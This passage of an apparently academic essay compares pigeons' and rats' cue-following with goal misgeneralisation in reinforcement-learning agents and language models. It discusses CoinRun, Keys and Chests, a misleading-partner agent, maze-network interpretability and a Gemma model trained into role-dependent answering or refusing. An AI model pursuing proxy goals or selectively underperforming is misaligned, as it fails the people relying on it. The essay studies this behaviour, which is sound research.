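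The second maze experiment removed position as a clue. The agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there). Both choices were consistent with its training, because the target had always been both yellow and a line. The experiment shows that this agent had come to rely on colour, but the gem was a wrong goal only if the trainers had meant the agent to collect lines.

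### Keys and Chests

Keys and Chests resembles an animal's search for signs of food more closely than the other games. The agent moves through a maze containing keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches, and if it touches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key is used up. Only opening a chest earns reward.

During training there were twice as many chests as keys, for example ten chests and five keys, so every key the agent collected let it open one more chest. In the test, Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions. With ten keys and five chests, only the first five keys the agent collects are useful.

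The agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could have had its reward sooner by skipping the extra ones. Occasionally it also spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys it already had, which appear as an inventory in the top right corner of the screen, and left the remaining chests unopened.

The keys in this game resemble the coins that the Brelands' raccoon wouldn't let go of. Each was both a tool for getting the reward and a reliable sign that reward was near, and each learner treated the object as worth pursuing in itself. But collecting keys had brought the agent more reward in training, whereas rubbing coins never brought the raccoon any food. Ordinary instrumental learning can explain why the agent collects too many keys, if it never learned that a key's value depends on how many chests are left.

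The agent's attempts to reach the keys in its inventory are harder to explain this way, because moving towards those keys could never collect them. They suggest that anything that looks like a key attracts the agent. A simpler possibility is that the network doesn't distinguish a key in the inventory from one in the maze.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the game so that training levels had three keys and ten chests, while test levels had ten keys and three chests. With standard training, their agents also scored well on the proxy goal but poorly on the true one, unless about a tenth of the training levels had the test's proportions.

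In another game, Shah and colleagues found that agents similarly kept pursuing something that was only a means to reward. Agents gained reward by eating apples and lost it by running into monsters. A shield earned no reward, but it destroyed the next monster the agent ran into. One group of agents trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were nearly always useful. In 200-step tests, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so they ate fewer apples than agents that had trained in long episodes. The shields had become useless because the agents had destroyed the monsters, not because anyone had changed the proportions of objects.

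### An actor and a critic with different proxies

In the CoinRun agent, the actor and the critic shared most of a network but had separate output layers. Langosco and colleagues examined the critic's estimates of future reward for 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no detectable difference. A map of which parts of the image affected the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

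Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. In a typical episode, the critic's value estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall. An actor that moved toward the states its critic rated highest would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, in all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it ran straight through and continued to the right. The agent had therefore learned two different proxies, with a critic that assigned high value to the wall and an actor that moved right.

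Langosco and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the actor and the critic to different *inductive biases*, the tendencies that make a learner pick up some patterns more readily than others. The two also had different tasks. The critic had to predict reward, and the wall was a good sign that reward was close, while the actor had to choose a direction, and moving right was usually correct. Training never corrected the mismatch because each successful run ended at the coin.

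This finding counts against treating the CoinRun agent as a sign-tracker. The critic's estimate is the closest thing in the agent to the Pavlovian value of a cue, and it had become tied to the wall. In models of the pecking pigeon, such a value adds directly to the strength of approach, whereas in CoinRun it helped train the actor but did not directly influence the actor's choices afterwards. Running through the wall therefore looks more like a habit than attraction to a cue. However, the agent had never encountered a permeable wall before, so its behaviour there is only indirect evidence about what made it run past the coin.

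### A partner that leads the wrong way

The CoinRun agent saw only the current image and had no memory, so it couldn't have discovered its mistake during a level. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had more opportunity to do so. It had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated landscape, in an order that changed between episodes. It gained reward for entering the correct next sphere, lost reward for entering a wrong one, and could observe the rewards it had received.

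During training, the agent sometimes had a partner that visited the spheres in the correct order and might disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order after the partner had gone. It received no reward for following as such, but a separate part of the training taught the network to predict the partner's position, which may have made the partner more prominent.

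For the test, Shah and colleagues introduced a partner that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it from sphere to sphere, kept losing reward, and did far worse than a policy of random moves. The agent came from an earlier project on how agents learn from others, and Shah and colleagues didn't design it to fail.

The agent was no longer training, so the losses didn't change its parameters. But it had a memory and could see its rewards, so it could have changed its behaviour within an episode. This makes it a closer match to the pigeon than the CoinRun agent is, because it had information about its losses while it was still following. However, the partner had always been right in training, so the agent had never needed to learn that a loss was a reason to stop following.

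Agents can learn to use feedback in this way when their training requires it. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a small agent that had to discover which of two hidden rules assigned shapes to buckets. It learned to try one possibility and switch if the feedback was bad.

Shah and colleagues also studied an agent that never stopped training. It earned reward by chopping down trees in a grid that held up to ten, and new trees grew faster when more were standing. By their formula, the chance of a new tree at each step was about 9% with one tree left and one in a million with none. At first the agent was so unskilled that getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down every tree in most copies of the grid. Its reward then stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave enough trees standing.

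*More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post about this work, argues that continued learning doesn't remove the problem, because every action tests what the agent has learned so far. The tree-chopping agent eventually corrected itself, but its mistake had removed almost all the rewards it could have learned from. In a version where trees couldn't regrow once they were all gone, it never recovered.

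### Looking for goals inside a network

These experiments infer goals from behaviour, but Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in the top right five-by-five region. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner.

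The agent reached the cheese in 71% of these mazes, so it had not simply replaced one goal with another. Three measures of distance predicted its choice correctly in 82% of cases. The cheese attracted the agent more when it was close in a straight line, even after Mini and colleagues allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it. Similarly, Köhler's dogs ran straight at food behind a fence only when they started close to it.

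Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network were most active at the location of the cheese. To test whether these channels affected behaviour, the researchers replaced the channels' activity with activity recorded in other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The researchers could often send the agent to a new part of the maze by raising a single one of the 32,768 activation values at that stage of the network. Moving the real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also track its location.

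This is good evidence that something inside the network represents the cheese, the intended goal, and helps to steer the agent. But Mini and colleagues did not find corresponding channels for the corner, the proxy. The network may represent the corner as a place to reach, or it may just tend to move up and right when the cheese has too little influence.

#### How old goals persist

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies how an agent's training history shapes its goals. Brown and Young trained 108 maze agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained most of them on a second object. They tested every agent with 276 pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which object it reached first.

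The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. Brown and Young calculated a single score for each object for a given agent, and the agent preferred the higher-scoring object in about 90% of the pairs they had not used in the calculation. Shape usually mattered more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues found the opposite with the yellow gem. Both groups used convolutional networks, a common design for processing images, so this type of network has no fixed preference for shape or colour.

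Features of the first object often remained attractive after the second stage of training. If the two objects shared a feature, that feature became more attractive, and the new feature of the second object gained less value than it otherwise would have. Brown and Young explain this with a model inspired by the psychologist Robert Rescorla's work on how animals learn associations. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training on an object changes those values until the sum reaches a fixed target $c$. If all features are equally easy to learn and don't affect one another, each of the object's two features changes in a training stage by

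$$\Delta w = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(c - V)$$

where $V$ is the object's value before that stage. Suppose $c$ is 4 and all values start at 0. Training on red crosses gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on red rings, "red" already supplies half of the target, so "red" rises only to 3 and "ring" to 1. "Cross" stays at 2, because the agent never meets a cross that fails to pay. A red cross is now worth 5 and a red ring 4, so the agent would prefer the old target to the one it has just trained on.

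The full model has ten such values and allows some features to be easier to learn than others. It predicted the preferences of agents with two training stages even when it had been fitted only to agents with one. But a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order probably matters less than the example suggests. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they couldn't measure how much agents with the same history differ. The model's values summarise behaviour, and they did not look for these values inside the networks.

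### Language models

Language models can also be drawn to an object that is no longer useful. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how GPT-OSS-20B navigates grids written as text. When it needed a key to open a door, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the door was gone but the key remained, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and the key lay on one of them, it collected the key in 67% of runs.

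Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training data that keys mean progress in games. They prompted the model to do this task without training it with reward, so the experiment doesn't show how the attraction arose. The 75% figure also needs some caution, because a random wrong move will often lead towards the key, and only about 3% of the moves were wrong.

They also trained separate classifiers to read a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right on the decoded map, so many errors may have come from a poor map rather than a different goal. But the model's choices changed only when they edited the activity in all layers at once, not in a single layer. The evidence that these representations control behaviour is therefore weaker than in the maze network.

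Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues give a controlled demonstration with reinforcement learning in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). They first taught a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to respond to multiple-choice questions in two roles. As "Alice", it answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B. As "Bob", it did the reverse. After this training, the model took each role about half the time.

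The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions with label A. The model's accuracy on these rose from 40% to 63%, and it took the role of Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on the same questions with label B fell from 40% to zero. Rewarding answers under label B had the opposite effect. The questions were identical under both labels, so the model still had the ability to answer them. Training had made it take the role that earned more reward more often, and it showed that role's behaviour even in situations where it received no training.

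In another version, the unhelpful role gave the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. Training under one label again damaged performance under the other. This version is closer to goal misgeneralisation, because the model had to use its knowledge of the correct answer to give the wrong one. However, Barzdukas and colleagues had planted both roles in advance, and the model only answered single questions. Their experiments show that correct rewards can select a policy that fails elsewhere, but they don't show how often ordinary training creates such policies.

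They also built a model whose behaviour depended on the year attached to a question. Training on questions from 2025 improved its answers for that year, but it still underperformed on questions from 2026 and 2027. Further training on 2026 questions corrected its answers for that year but did not improve those for 2027.

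## Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The case for using the pecking pigeon as a model of goal misgeneralisation rests on five claims about the two learners:

1. A feature of the surroundings reliably went with reward while the learner was learning.
2. That link later broke or reversed.
3. The learner kept its skills.
4. The learner directs its behaviour at the feature.
5. The learner experiences the cost of this behaviour and persists.

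The claims about reward, change and skill are roughly true of both pigeons and agents, and the claim about direction is true of some agents. The comparison is weak on persistence. The pigeon is worth studying because it keeps following the cue despite its losses, but in most tests, agents have no chance to learn from theirs.

### Reward, change and skill

Langosco and colleagues name two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training has to vary enough for the agent to learn skills instead of memorising a sequence of moves, and some proxy has to correlate with reward during training but not later. They consider both conditions weak because almost every realistic task meets them. The pigeon's key light is such a proxy, since it comes before grain. The first condition hardly applies to the pigeon, which already knows how to peck and eat when it enters the chamber.

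But the feature became linked to reward differently in the two cases. The key lights up regardless of what the bird does, whereas the CoinRun agent reached the end wall only by running there. The partner in the sphere task that Shah and colleagues describe is a better match for the light because it appeared and moved independently of the agent.

Similar behaviour can arise without reward. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which a computer asked for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model asked what 6 was before answering. It had apparently copied the routine of asking first, which nobody had rewarded, so the learned value of a cue can't explain every case that looks like cue-following.

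It is hard to judge whether a pigeon has the skill its task requires. Shah and colleagues provisionally call a model capable of a task if a little tuning would make it perform well. Pigeons on an omission schedule get plenty of tuning, sometimes more than a thousand trials, and some never do well. By that standard, the most persistent birds lack the ability to collect their grain, and their pecking would not be goal misgeneralisation. Yet the same birds refrain from pecking on many trials and then eat the grain, so they can perform every movement the task requires, even though they can't hold back reliably. Whether to call this a missing skill or a wrong goal is partly a matter of definition, and the same doubt would arise about an agent that kept following a proxy through long retraining.

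### What the learner is aiming at

The pigeon aims its pecks at an object, the lit key. The CoinRun agent ran straight through the wall when it could, so its target was probably a direction rather than an object.

Shah and colleagues' shield-collecting agent is more like the pigeon. It had eaten some apples during training, so its experience contained the information that only apples give reward, yet it kept collecting shields after they became useless. Agents trained in longer episodes picked up useless shields about as often as an agent moving at random. The random agent is a useful baseline because any agent wandering around a small grid will run into some shields.

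The partner-following agent differs from the pigeon in that it seems to use its partner as a source of information about where to go, while the pigeon treats the light as something to peck. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the original paper on this agent, reports that it follows a partner along an incorrect path and then repeats that path after the partner has gone. Attraction to the partner can't explain the repetition, because the partner is no longer there. The agent must have stored either the route or the order of the spheres, and the experiments don't show which.

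### Persistence with and without learning

Langosco and colleagues tested their agents in situations they had not encountered in training, and did not let them learn during the tests. The CoinRun agent also had no memory. Nothing that happened in one run could affect the next, so its repeated failure needs no special explanation.

The simple rule for learning action values gives a rough idea of how long the mistake would last if the agent went on learning. Suppose a learner can run to the wall or go to the coin. After training, running to the wall has a value of 1, and going to the coin has a value of 0 because the learner has never tried it separately. Then the coin moves, so that running to the wall earns 0 and going to the coin earns 1.

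With $\mu = 5$ and a learning rate of 0.2, the learner at first runs to the wall on 99% of trials. Each failure lowers the value of running to the wall by a fifth. After ten failures, that value is about 0.11, and the learner has a 37% chance of trying the coin. One success raises that chance to 61%. With more experience, the learner runs to the wall on fewer than 1% of trials. A simulated pigeon with the same $\mu$ and a Pavlovian weight of 0.8 settles at pecking on 62% of trials, however long the omission schedule lasts.

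An actor-critic agent might take longer to correct itself. Its actor learns from the critic's prediction errors, and these disappear once the critic has learned to expect nothing. If the critic's estimate starts at 1 and no reward ever comes, the errors are −1, −0.8, −0.64 and so on, and their sum can never go beyond

$$-1 - 0.8 - 0.64 - \dots = -\frac{1}{1 - 0.8} = -5$$

however often the agent fails. If this isn't enough to change the actor's preference, the agent will keep running to the wall until it happens to hit the coin. This is an inference from a simplified learning rule, not an experimental result. In CoinRun, agents do sometimes bump into the coin by accident, which would give the actor something to learn from.

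This kind of persistence would have a different cause from the pigeon's. The agent would keep making the mistake because it had too little experience of the better option, whereas a pigeon on an omission schedule gets that experience whenever it refrains from pecking and gets food.

The tree-chopping agent, which never stopped training, had a similar shortage of experience. Shah and colleagues measured its attraction to trees on a scale where 0 roughly matches random movement and 1 always going for the trees. While it was destroying its forests, it was still noticeably attracted to trees even when only one to three were left. After that, most of its 256 copies of the grid had no trees, so it had almost nothing to learn from. Later, its score was close to zero with up to six trees standing and rose sharply at seven.

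The partner-following agent had more information about its mistake. Shah and colleagues wanted it to follow the misleading partner at first, notice the penalty for entering a wrong sphere, and then explore on its own. But its parameters were frozen, and training hadn't taught it to stop following when penalised. The agent is like a bird that can see the empty feeder but can no longer form new associations. Shah and colleagues note that doing nothing or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, while this agent accumulated large losses.

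Developers may also limit learning on purpose. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an essay on how continued learning reshapes an AI's motives, considers blocking some of these changes so that the AI doesn't learn to exploit flaws in its reward. It warns that what the AI ends up wanting would then depend on what it learned early. Such an agent could go on learning facts and skills while keeping a mistaken goal. It would then know the cost of its behaviour and persist, as the pigeon seems to, but it would persist because its developers had protected the goal from correction.

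### A cue that still predicts reward

Continued training would not be enough to put an agent in the pigeon's position, because most tests of agents also break the link between cue and reward in a different way. Under omission, grain still follows the light whenever the bird doesn't peck, so the light keeps some of its value. When researchers place the coin at random, the end wall does little to predict where the coin is. An agent that kept training with random placement would face something closer to extinction, in which the cue's value fades towards zero.

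The misleading partner always goes to a wrong sphere next, so it has become a reliable sign of where not to go. An agent that kept learning could come to avoid the partner's choices, or even use them to rule out one of the spheres.

Of the existing tests, Keys and Chests comes closest to preserving the link between cue and reward. Some keys still lead to reward, so an agent that kept training would have good reason to go on valuing them. However, collecting an extra key only wastes time, whereas a pigeon's peck cancels the grain.

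A proper omission schedule for the partner-following agent would keep the partner reliable and cancel the reward only when the agent followed the partner closely. The agent could still earn the reward by watching from a distance, remembering the order and visiting the spheres afterwards. It already has much of the skill for this, since it learned in training to remember the order after the partner had gone. If it kept learning under this schedule, tried keeping its distance often enough to benefit, and still followed the partner closely, its behaviour would closely resemble negative automaintenance.

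### Agents that could contain the pigeon's loop

The pigeon's feedback loop can arise in an agent only if a cue gains value whatever the agent does, and this value favours approaching the cue. The approach must then reduce reward, which lowers the cue's value again. Guidi, Shan and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* that adding the same value to every action does not affect choice. They also note that standard actor-critic models cannot fully explain Pavlovian behaviour, because some responses driven by reflex or motivation occur independently of instrumental control.

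In ordinary actor-critic agents, the value of a cue does influence actions, but only indirectly, through learning. Dayan and colleagues note that these agents learn long sequences of actions through conditioned reinforcement, so the actor can learn to seek out a cue that the critic values highly. If touching the cue begins to cancel the reward, the actor will learn from the new prediction errors to stop. Meanwhile, the critic's estimate adds nothing to the strength of approach.

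If the actor and critic share most of a network, as they did in CoinRun, training the critic may also change how the actor processes the cue. Learning to predict reward strengthens the features that detect the cue, and the actor uses the same features. This probably makes the cue more prominent without making it attractive, because the actor still has to learn what to do when it detects the cue. This is an inference from how such networks learn, but it fits the CoinRun agent, whose critic valued the wall while its actor ran through it.

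#### Navigation agents with a Pavlovian component

Two papers from 2026 describe agents with a deliberate Pavlovian bias. In *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation* (Shan, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), four simulated agents search for a radio transmitter in a building laid out as a 24 by 36 grid of one-metre-wide cells. Doors and windows, which the researchers call gates, lead to places with a clear line to the transmitter and serve as cues for a good outcome. Areas where the agents have no GPS serve as cues for a bad one.

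Each agent scores an action $a$ in position $s$ by adding a bias to the action's learned value:

$$\text{score}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \beta\,g(s,a)$$

If the action takes the agent through a gate from a place without a clear line to the transmitter, $g$ is $|V(s)|$, the size of the position's learned value. If the action takes the agent into an area without GPS, $g$ is $-|V(s)|$. Otherwise, $g$ is 0. The value $V$ changes after every step, whatever the agent does, as the value of the pigeon's key does in Dayan and colleagues' model. Shan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1.

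Agents with the Pavlovian bias learned to find the transmitter sooner, and the version that also planned ahead settled into efficient behaviour after about 200 of its 1,200 episodes. These results are averages over 40 simulations, and Guidi and colleagues found a similar benefit over 60 simulations with slightly different settings. The cues stayed reliable throughout both studies, so neither measured how much the bias hurts performance when following cues cancels reward.

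The formula gives an idea of what would happen under an omission schedule. Suppose that stepping through a gate cancels a reward of 1 and that the agent gets the reward if it stays out. Once the agent has learned these values, and if $v$ is the proportion of trials on which it stays out, the balance point is

$$v = \sigma\bigl(\mu\,(1 - \beta v)\bigr)$$

With $\mu = 5$ and $\beta = 1$, $v$ is about 0.76, so the agent would still enter the gate on 24% of trials. With $\beta = 4$, it would enter on 71%. Shan and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1. At that setting the bias can never exceed the value of staying out, so a more decisive agent would enter much less often. Their design therefore contains the pigeon's loop, but it would produce frequent, lasting cue-following only with a stronger bias.

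This calculation leaves out the reward of 8 that the agents also received for moving into a gate, compared with 100 for completing the search. They learned their action values partly from this extra reward, so an agent that kept entering gates might have been collecting it. That would be a case of faulty reward, like the agent that stayed at the top of its ladder in Montezuma's Revenge. To test for negative automaintenance, researchers would have to remove the extra reward and keep the bias.

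The direction of the agent's bias is also more rigid than that of the pigeon's response. The agent could learn how strongly to approach gates, but only its designers could make it avoid them. The formula uses the size of $V$ and ignores its sign, so a position with a strongly negative value would push the agent through a nearby gate as hard as one with a strongly positive value, whereas pigeons don't peck a light that predicts a strong shock.

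Guidi and colleagues propose that agents learn which cues deserve a bonus. During initial exploration, each agent would record how much reward usually follows a possible cue, and the cue would then receive a bonus proportional to that reward. If the agent didn't update these bonuses later, it would still be attracted to a gate that had stopped being useful. This would be a form of goal misgeneralisation in an agent that was otherwise still learning. If the agent did keep updating the bonuses and the gate still predicted reward, the agent would be closer to the pigeon.

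#### Looking for the same bias in ordinary agents

A large network might acquire such a bias without anyone designing it. A test for the bias could be based on *Pavlovian–instrumental transfer*, in which a cue for reward makes an animal work harder at an action it learned separately. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* applies the feature model to rats and proposes that values attached to features may help explain this effect.

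To test an agent, researchers could first train it to perform an action for reward. In separate sessions, they could present a new object before rewards that arrived whatever the agent did. They would then show the object while the agent could perform the action, but give no reward. If the agent performed the action more often or moved off course towards the object, the object's value would be affecting its behaviour even though approaching the object had never earned anything. A second object, unrelated to reward, would control for distraction.

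### Inherited approach and learned biases

Pigeons inherit their tendency to approach and peck at signs of food, whereas an agent's biases come from its architecture and training data. This difference does not by itself make the comparison misleading, because the origin of a bias matters less than its effect. Dayan and colleagues point out that if a pigeon's inherited response to signs of food were to hold still, the same mechanism would help it learn the omission schedule. The pigeon fails because the schedule penalises the response it inherited. Langosco and colleagues similarly think that whether an agent learns a bad proxy depends mostly on its inductive biases and how well they match the task.

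The objection is stronger when applied to how easily learning can change the bias. A pigeon can learn that a light no longer predicts food, but it may be largely unable to change the rule that makes it approach whatever does predict food. Dayan and colleagues think that evolution largely set the strength of this rule, although experience may adjust it. In an ordinary agent, further training can change any of the network's parameters, so a learned bias has no such protection. Shan and colleagues' agents are an exception, because their designers fixed $\beta$ and the direction of each response, much as evolution did for the pigeon.

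The pigeon's bias is also more general than the biases researchers have found in most trained agents. A lit key means nothing to a pigeon at first, but the bird starts pecking it within a few dozen pairings. The agents' known biases are mostly towards particular things they met in training, such as the right-hand side, the colour yellow or keys. A closer match would be an agent that began to approach any new object once it predicted reward. Training on many different tasks might produce such an agent, if approaching signs of reward helped in nearly all of them. This is speculation, but researchers could check it using the test with a new object.

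### Whether an unrewarded tendency fades

Langosco and colleagues compare training with evolution, which favours leaving many descendants but produced people who care more about things like food and love. A common reply is that evolution shaped people's tastes only indirectly, through the brain's reward system. People learn to like ice cream because eating it triggers that system. On this view, an agent's bad habits are easier to prevent than the analogy suggests, because developers can decide what to reward, and the agent won't become more inclined to take an action that brings no reward. A stronger version of the claim is that an existing tendency will fade once reward stops.

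Negative automaintenance contradicts both versions if they are meant as laws about all learners. The ten untrained pigeons that Williams and Williams put on an omission schedule had never received grain after pecking the key, yet all of them started pecking it, and only one stopped. A defender of the claim could answer that grain did follow movements close to a peck, such as stepping up to the key. That is a fair point, but it also shows that rewarding similar actions can still encourage an action that is never rewarded itself.

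Reward still affects pecking, however. Under omission, trials with a peck go unrewarded, but grain still follows the light on trials without one. Pigeons eventually peck very little when grain stops altogether, and many nearly stop under omission too. The results therefore support the claim that a tendency fades when its cue no longer predicts reward, but they count against the claim that it always fades when the action itself goes unrewarded.

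Punishment is no more certain to work than withholding reward. Dayan and colleagues mention a report that squirrel monkeys bit their restraining leash more when experimenters punished them for biting it. The monkeys may have bitten because the punishment hurt or frightened them, in which case each punishment would have provoked the response it was meant to suppress.

The claim is closer to the truth for an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent. If the agent keeps training and tries alternatives to an action, the action should become rare if it earns less reward than they do. The claim does not apply to a frozen agent, whose tendencies stay the same whatever rewards it gets. It also assumes that developers control the reward. Once an agent learns from its own experience in the outside world, developers control only the system that assigns reward and have less influence over which actions it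 rewards.

People who defend the claim usually accept that a bad tendency can arise without direct reward, for example when a misleading pattern in the training data makes an agent generalise wrongly. The pigeon example raises the further possibility that reward for something else keeps the tendency going. If a trainer stopped rewarding an agent with the pigeon's bias for following its partner, but the partner still showed the way to reward, the agent would still value the partner and might keep following it.

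## Why some individuals follow the cue and others do not

Most of the pigeons in the 1969 experiment kept pecking the key even though pecking it cancelled their food, but P19 learned not to peck it. Nobody knows what made that bird different. Researchers know more about a similar difference among rats, because they can measure it with a lever that the rats can approach without losing food.

### Sorting rats by what they approach

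Keefer and colleagues used a typical version of the task. Twenty-five times a day, a lever slid into the chamber for ten seconds and withdrew, and two pellets dropped into a food cup beside it. The pellets came whatever the rat did, so a sign-tracker gnawing the lever and a goal-tracker waiting at the cup got the same food, and the lever predicted it equally well for both.

Each rat gets a score between −1 (only the cup) and +1 (only the lever), which is the average of three differences:

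$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{3}\left[\frac{D_L - D_C}{D_L + D_C} + \frac{t_C - t_L}{10} + (p_L - p_C)\right]$$

$D$ is the time the rat spends touching the lever ($L$) or the cup ($C$), $t$ is the average number of seconds before it first touches each, and $p$ is the share of trials on which it touches each. Suppose a rat touches the lever for four seconds of an average trial and the cup for one, so its contact-time term is 0.6. It reaches the lever after three seconds and the cup after seven, so its delay term is 0.4. It touches the lever on 80% of trials and the cup on 40%, so its share-of-trials term is also 0.4. Its score is about 0.47.

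The types are convenient divisions of a continuous range, and studies divide it at different points. Keefer and colleagues would class this rat as a sign-tracker, because they set the cut-offs at +0.33 and −0.33 and called the rats in between intermediates. *Chemogenetic Inhibition of Lateral Hypothalamus Inputs to the Paraventricular Thalamus Reduces Goal-Tracking* (Iglesias, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) used +0.5 and −0.5, which would make the same rat an intermediate.

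The proportions of sign-trackers, goal-trackers and intermediates vary a good deal between laboratories, and there is probably no typical proportion for rats in general. After five sessions, Keefer and colleagues had 19 sign-trackers, 14 intermediates and 15 goal-trackers. A group of 20 rats in another laboratory included only three goal-trackers. Iglesias and colleagues had 21 sign-trackers, 23 intermediates and 16 goal-trackers in one group of 60, but they had ordered these rats from colonies that had previously produced an even mix. Their rats could also eat freely between sessions, while the other two laboratories kept theirs hungry.

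The equipment can also misclassify a rat, because it registers a lever contact only if the lever moves. When Townsend and Smith compared the scores with video, they found that most of their "intermediates" spent their time at the lever, and many bit and grabbed it. One rat seemed to have learned nothing because it hardly ever pressed the lever or visited the cup, but the video showed it sniffing and lightly touching the lever. Townsend and Smith recommend calling a rat a sign-tracker if at least 75% of its behaviour is directed at the cue.

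A different test supports the view that sign-trackers value the lever itself. Iglesias and colleagues let rats poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear for two seconds, without any food. Sign-trackers did this more than the other rats.

### What goes with the difference

The best-known biological difference is in dopamine release, which Flagel and colleagues measured in 2011 as rats learned the lever task. In sign-trackers, the burst of dopamine moved from the food to the lever, much as a temporal-difference error moves to the earliest sign of reward. This shift did not occur in goal-trackers, although they also learned that the lever predicted food. When the researchers blocked dopamine during training, sign-trackers failed to learn their response, but goal-trackers learned theirs, as later tests without the drug showed.

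*Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons* treats this dopamine signal as the prediction error of the model's feature system. The planning system can learn without the signal. The drug experiment is therefore better evidence for a separate planning system than anything researchers have found in pigeons. The model also predicts that a pigeon's dopamine will dip when it pecks and the key goes dark without grain.

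#### Learning from reward and learning how things lead to one another

Sign-trackers also learn differently in a task unrelated to approaching a cue. In *Reward-Mediated, Model-Free Reinforcement-Learning Mechanisms in Pavlovian and Instrumental Tasks Are Related*, Moin Afshar, Cinotti and colleagues (2023) scored 20 rats on the lever task, then trained the same rats to choose between two levers, each of which usually lit its own pair of holes. Poking a lit hole sometimes earned sweetened milk. In the final version, a lever lit its usual pair on 70% of trials and the other lever's pair on 30%.

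The unusual trials distinguish two ways of learning. Suppose a rat presses the left lever, gets the holes that the right lever normally leads to, and earns milk there. A *model-free* learner, which strengthens whatever it did before a reward, will press left again. A *model-based* learner, which knows which holes each lever usually leads to, will press right, because that is the more reliable way to get back to the hole where it earned milk.

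The rats used both model-free learning and planning. Those with higher sign-tracking scores were more inclined to repeat a choice that had just earned milk, as a model-free learner would, but their use of the task's structure did not differ detectably from that of the other rats. Sign-tracking therefore seems to go with a strong effect of reward. With only three true goal-trackers, however, the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference in planning. Moin Afshar and colleagues split the group at its median score, so many of their "low sign-tracking" rats were intermediates. All the rats had also done the lever task first, and both tasks used levers.

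Moin Afshar and colleagues also estimated a Pavlovian weight for each rat with a version of Lesaint's model, but they reversed ω so that 1 meant pure planning. Rats with more weight on the feature system were more model-free in the milk task weeks later. However, the estimated weight was almost interchangeable with the simple lever score (absolute rank correlation 0.89), so the result supports a stable difference between rats more than it supports the model. The pigeon studies offer no comparable evidence that ω is a lasting trait.

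#### The rats in between

Iglesias and colleagues studied the intermediates, which switch between lever and cup. They gave rats engineered receptors that let a drug quieten the pathway from the lateral hypothalamus to the paraventricular thalamus. Earlier work had linked both regions to sign-tracking, so they expected the drug to make the lever less attractive.

Rats given the drug went to the lever as much as before but visited the food cup less. The change came mainly from the intermediates. The drug had no detectable effect on confirmed sign-trackers or goal-trackers, and no effect on rats without the receptors. Iglesias and colleagues speculate that the intermediates were easier to influence because they were more flexible. The groups were small, with 11 treated and seven untreated intermediates, and sign-trackers visited the cup so rarely that a reduction would have been hard to see.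 If the finding holds up, animals that have not settled on one response are easier to shift than those that have.

### How long training changes a rat

A rat's type can change with experience. Keefer and colleagues extended their 48 rats' training to 17 sessions, and the goal-trackers gradually spent more time at the lever and less at the cup. When the researchers scored the rats again, only eight were still goal-trackers, and the number of sign-trackers had risen from 19 to 30.

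Keefer and colleagues expected the rats that had moved to the lever to become as insensitive to the food's value as sign-trackers often are. They tested this by filling each rat up on either the training pellets or ordinary chow. The original goal-trackers responded less after filling up on pellets, both early and late in training. In the late test, they seemed to make fewer lever contacts as well as fewer visits to the cup, although the lever result was statistically borderline. The original sign-trackers responded less after pellets only late in training.

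Keefer and colleagues got a different result with illness. They took another 38 rats with 17 sessions of training and paired the pellets with illness in the home cage. Goal-trackers and intermediates then responded less in the chamber, but sign-trackers did not. Later tests showed that the aversion had carried over to the chamber in all groups, so the sign-trackers approached the lever even though they no longer wanted the food there. This can't be explained by Amaya and colleagues' idea that rats may refuse a food in one place and accept it in another. Keefer and colleagues suggest that a full rat can respond to its present state, while a rat that was ill days earlier has to work out that the lever now predicts something bad.

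Two rats can gnaw the same lever and still differ in what would make them stop. Someone who saw only the late training sessions could not tell whether a rat had always been a sign-tracker or had once been a goal-tracker.

### Two kinds of pigeon, or two procedures

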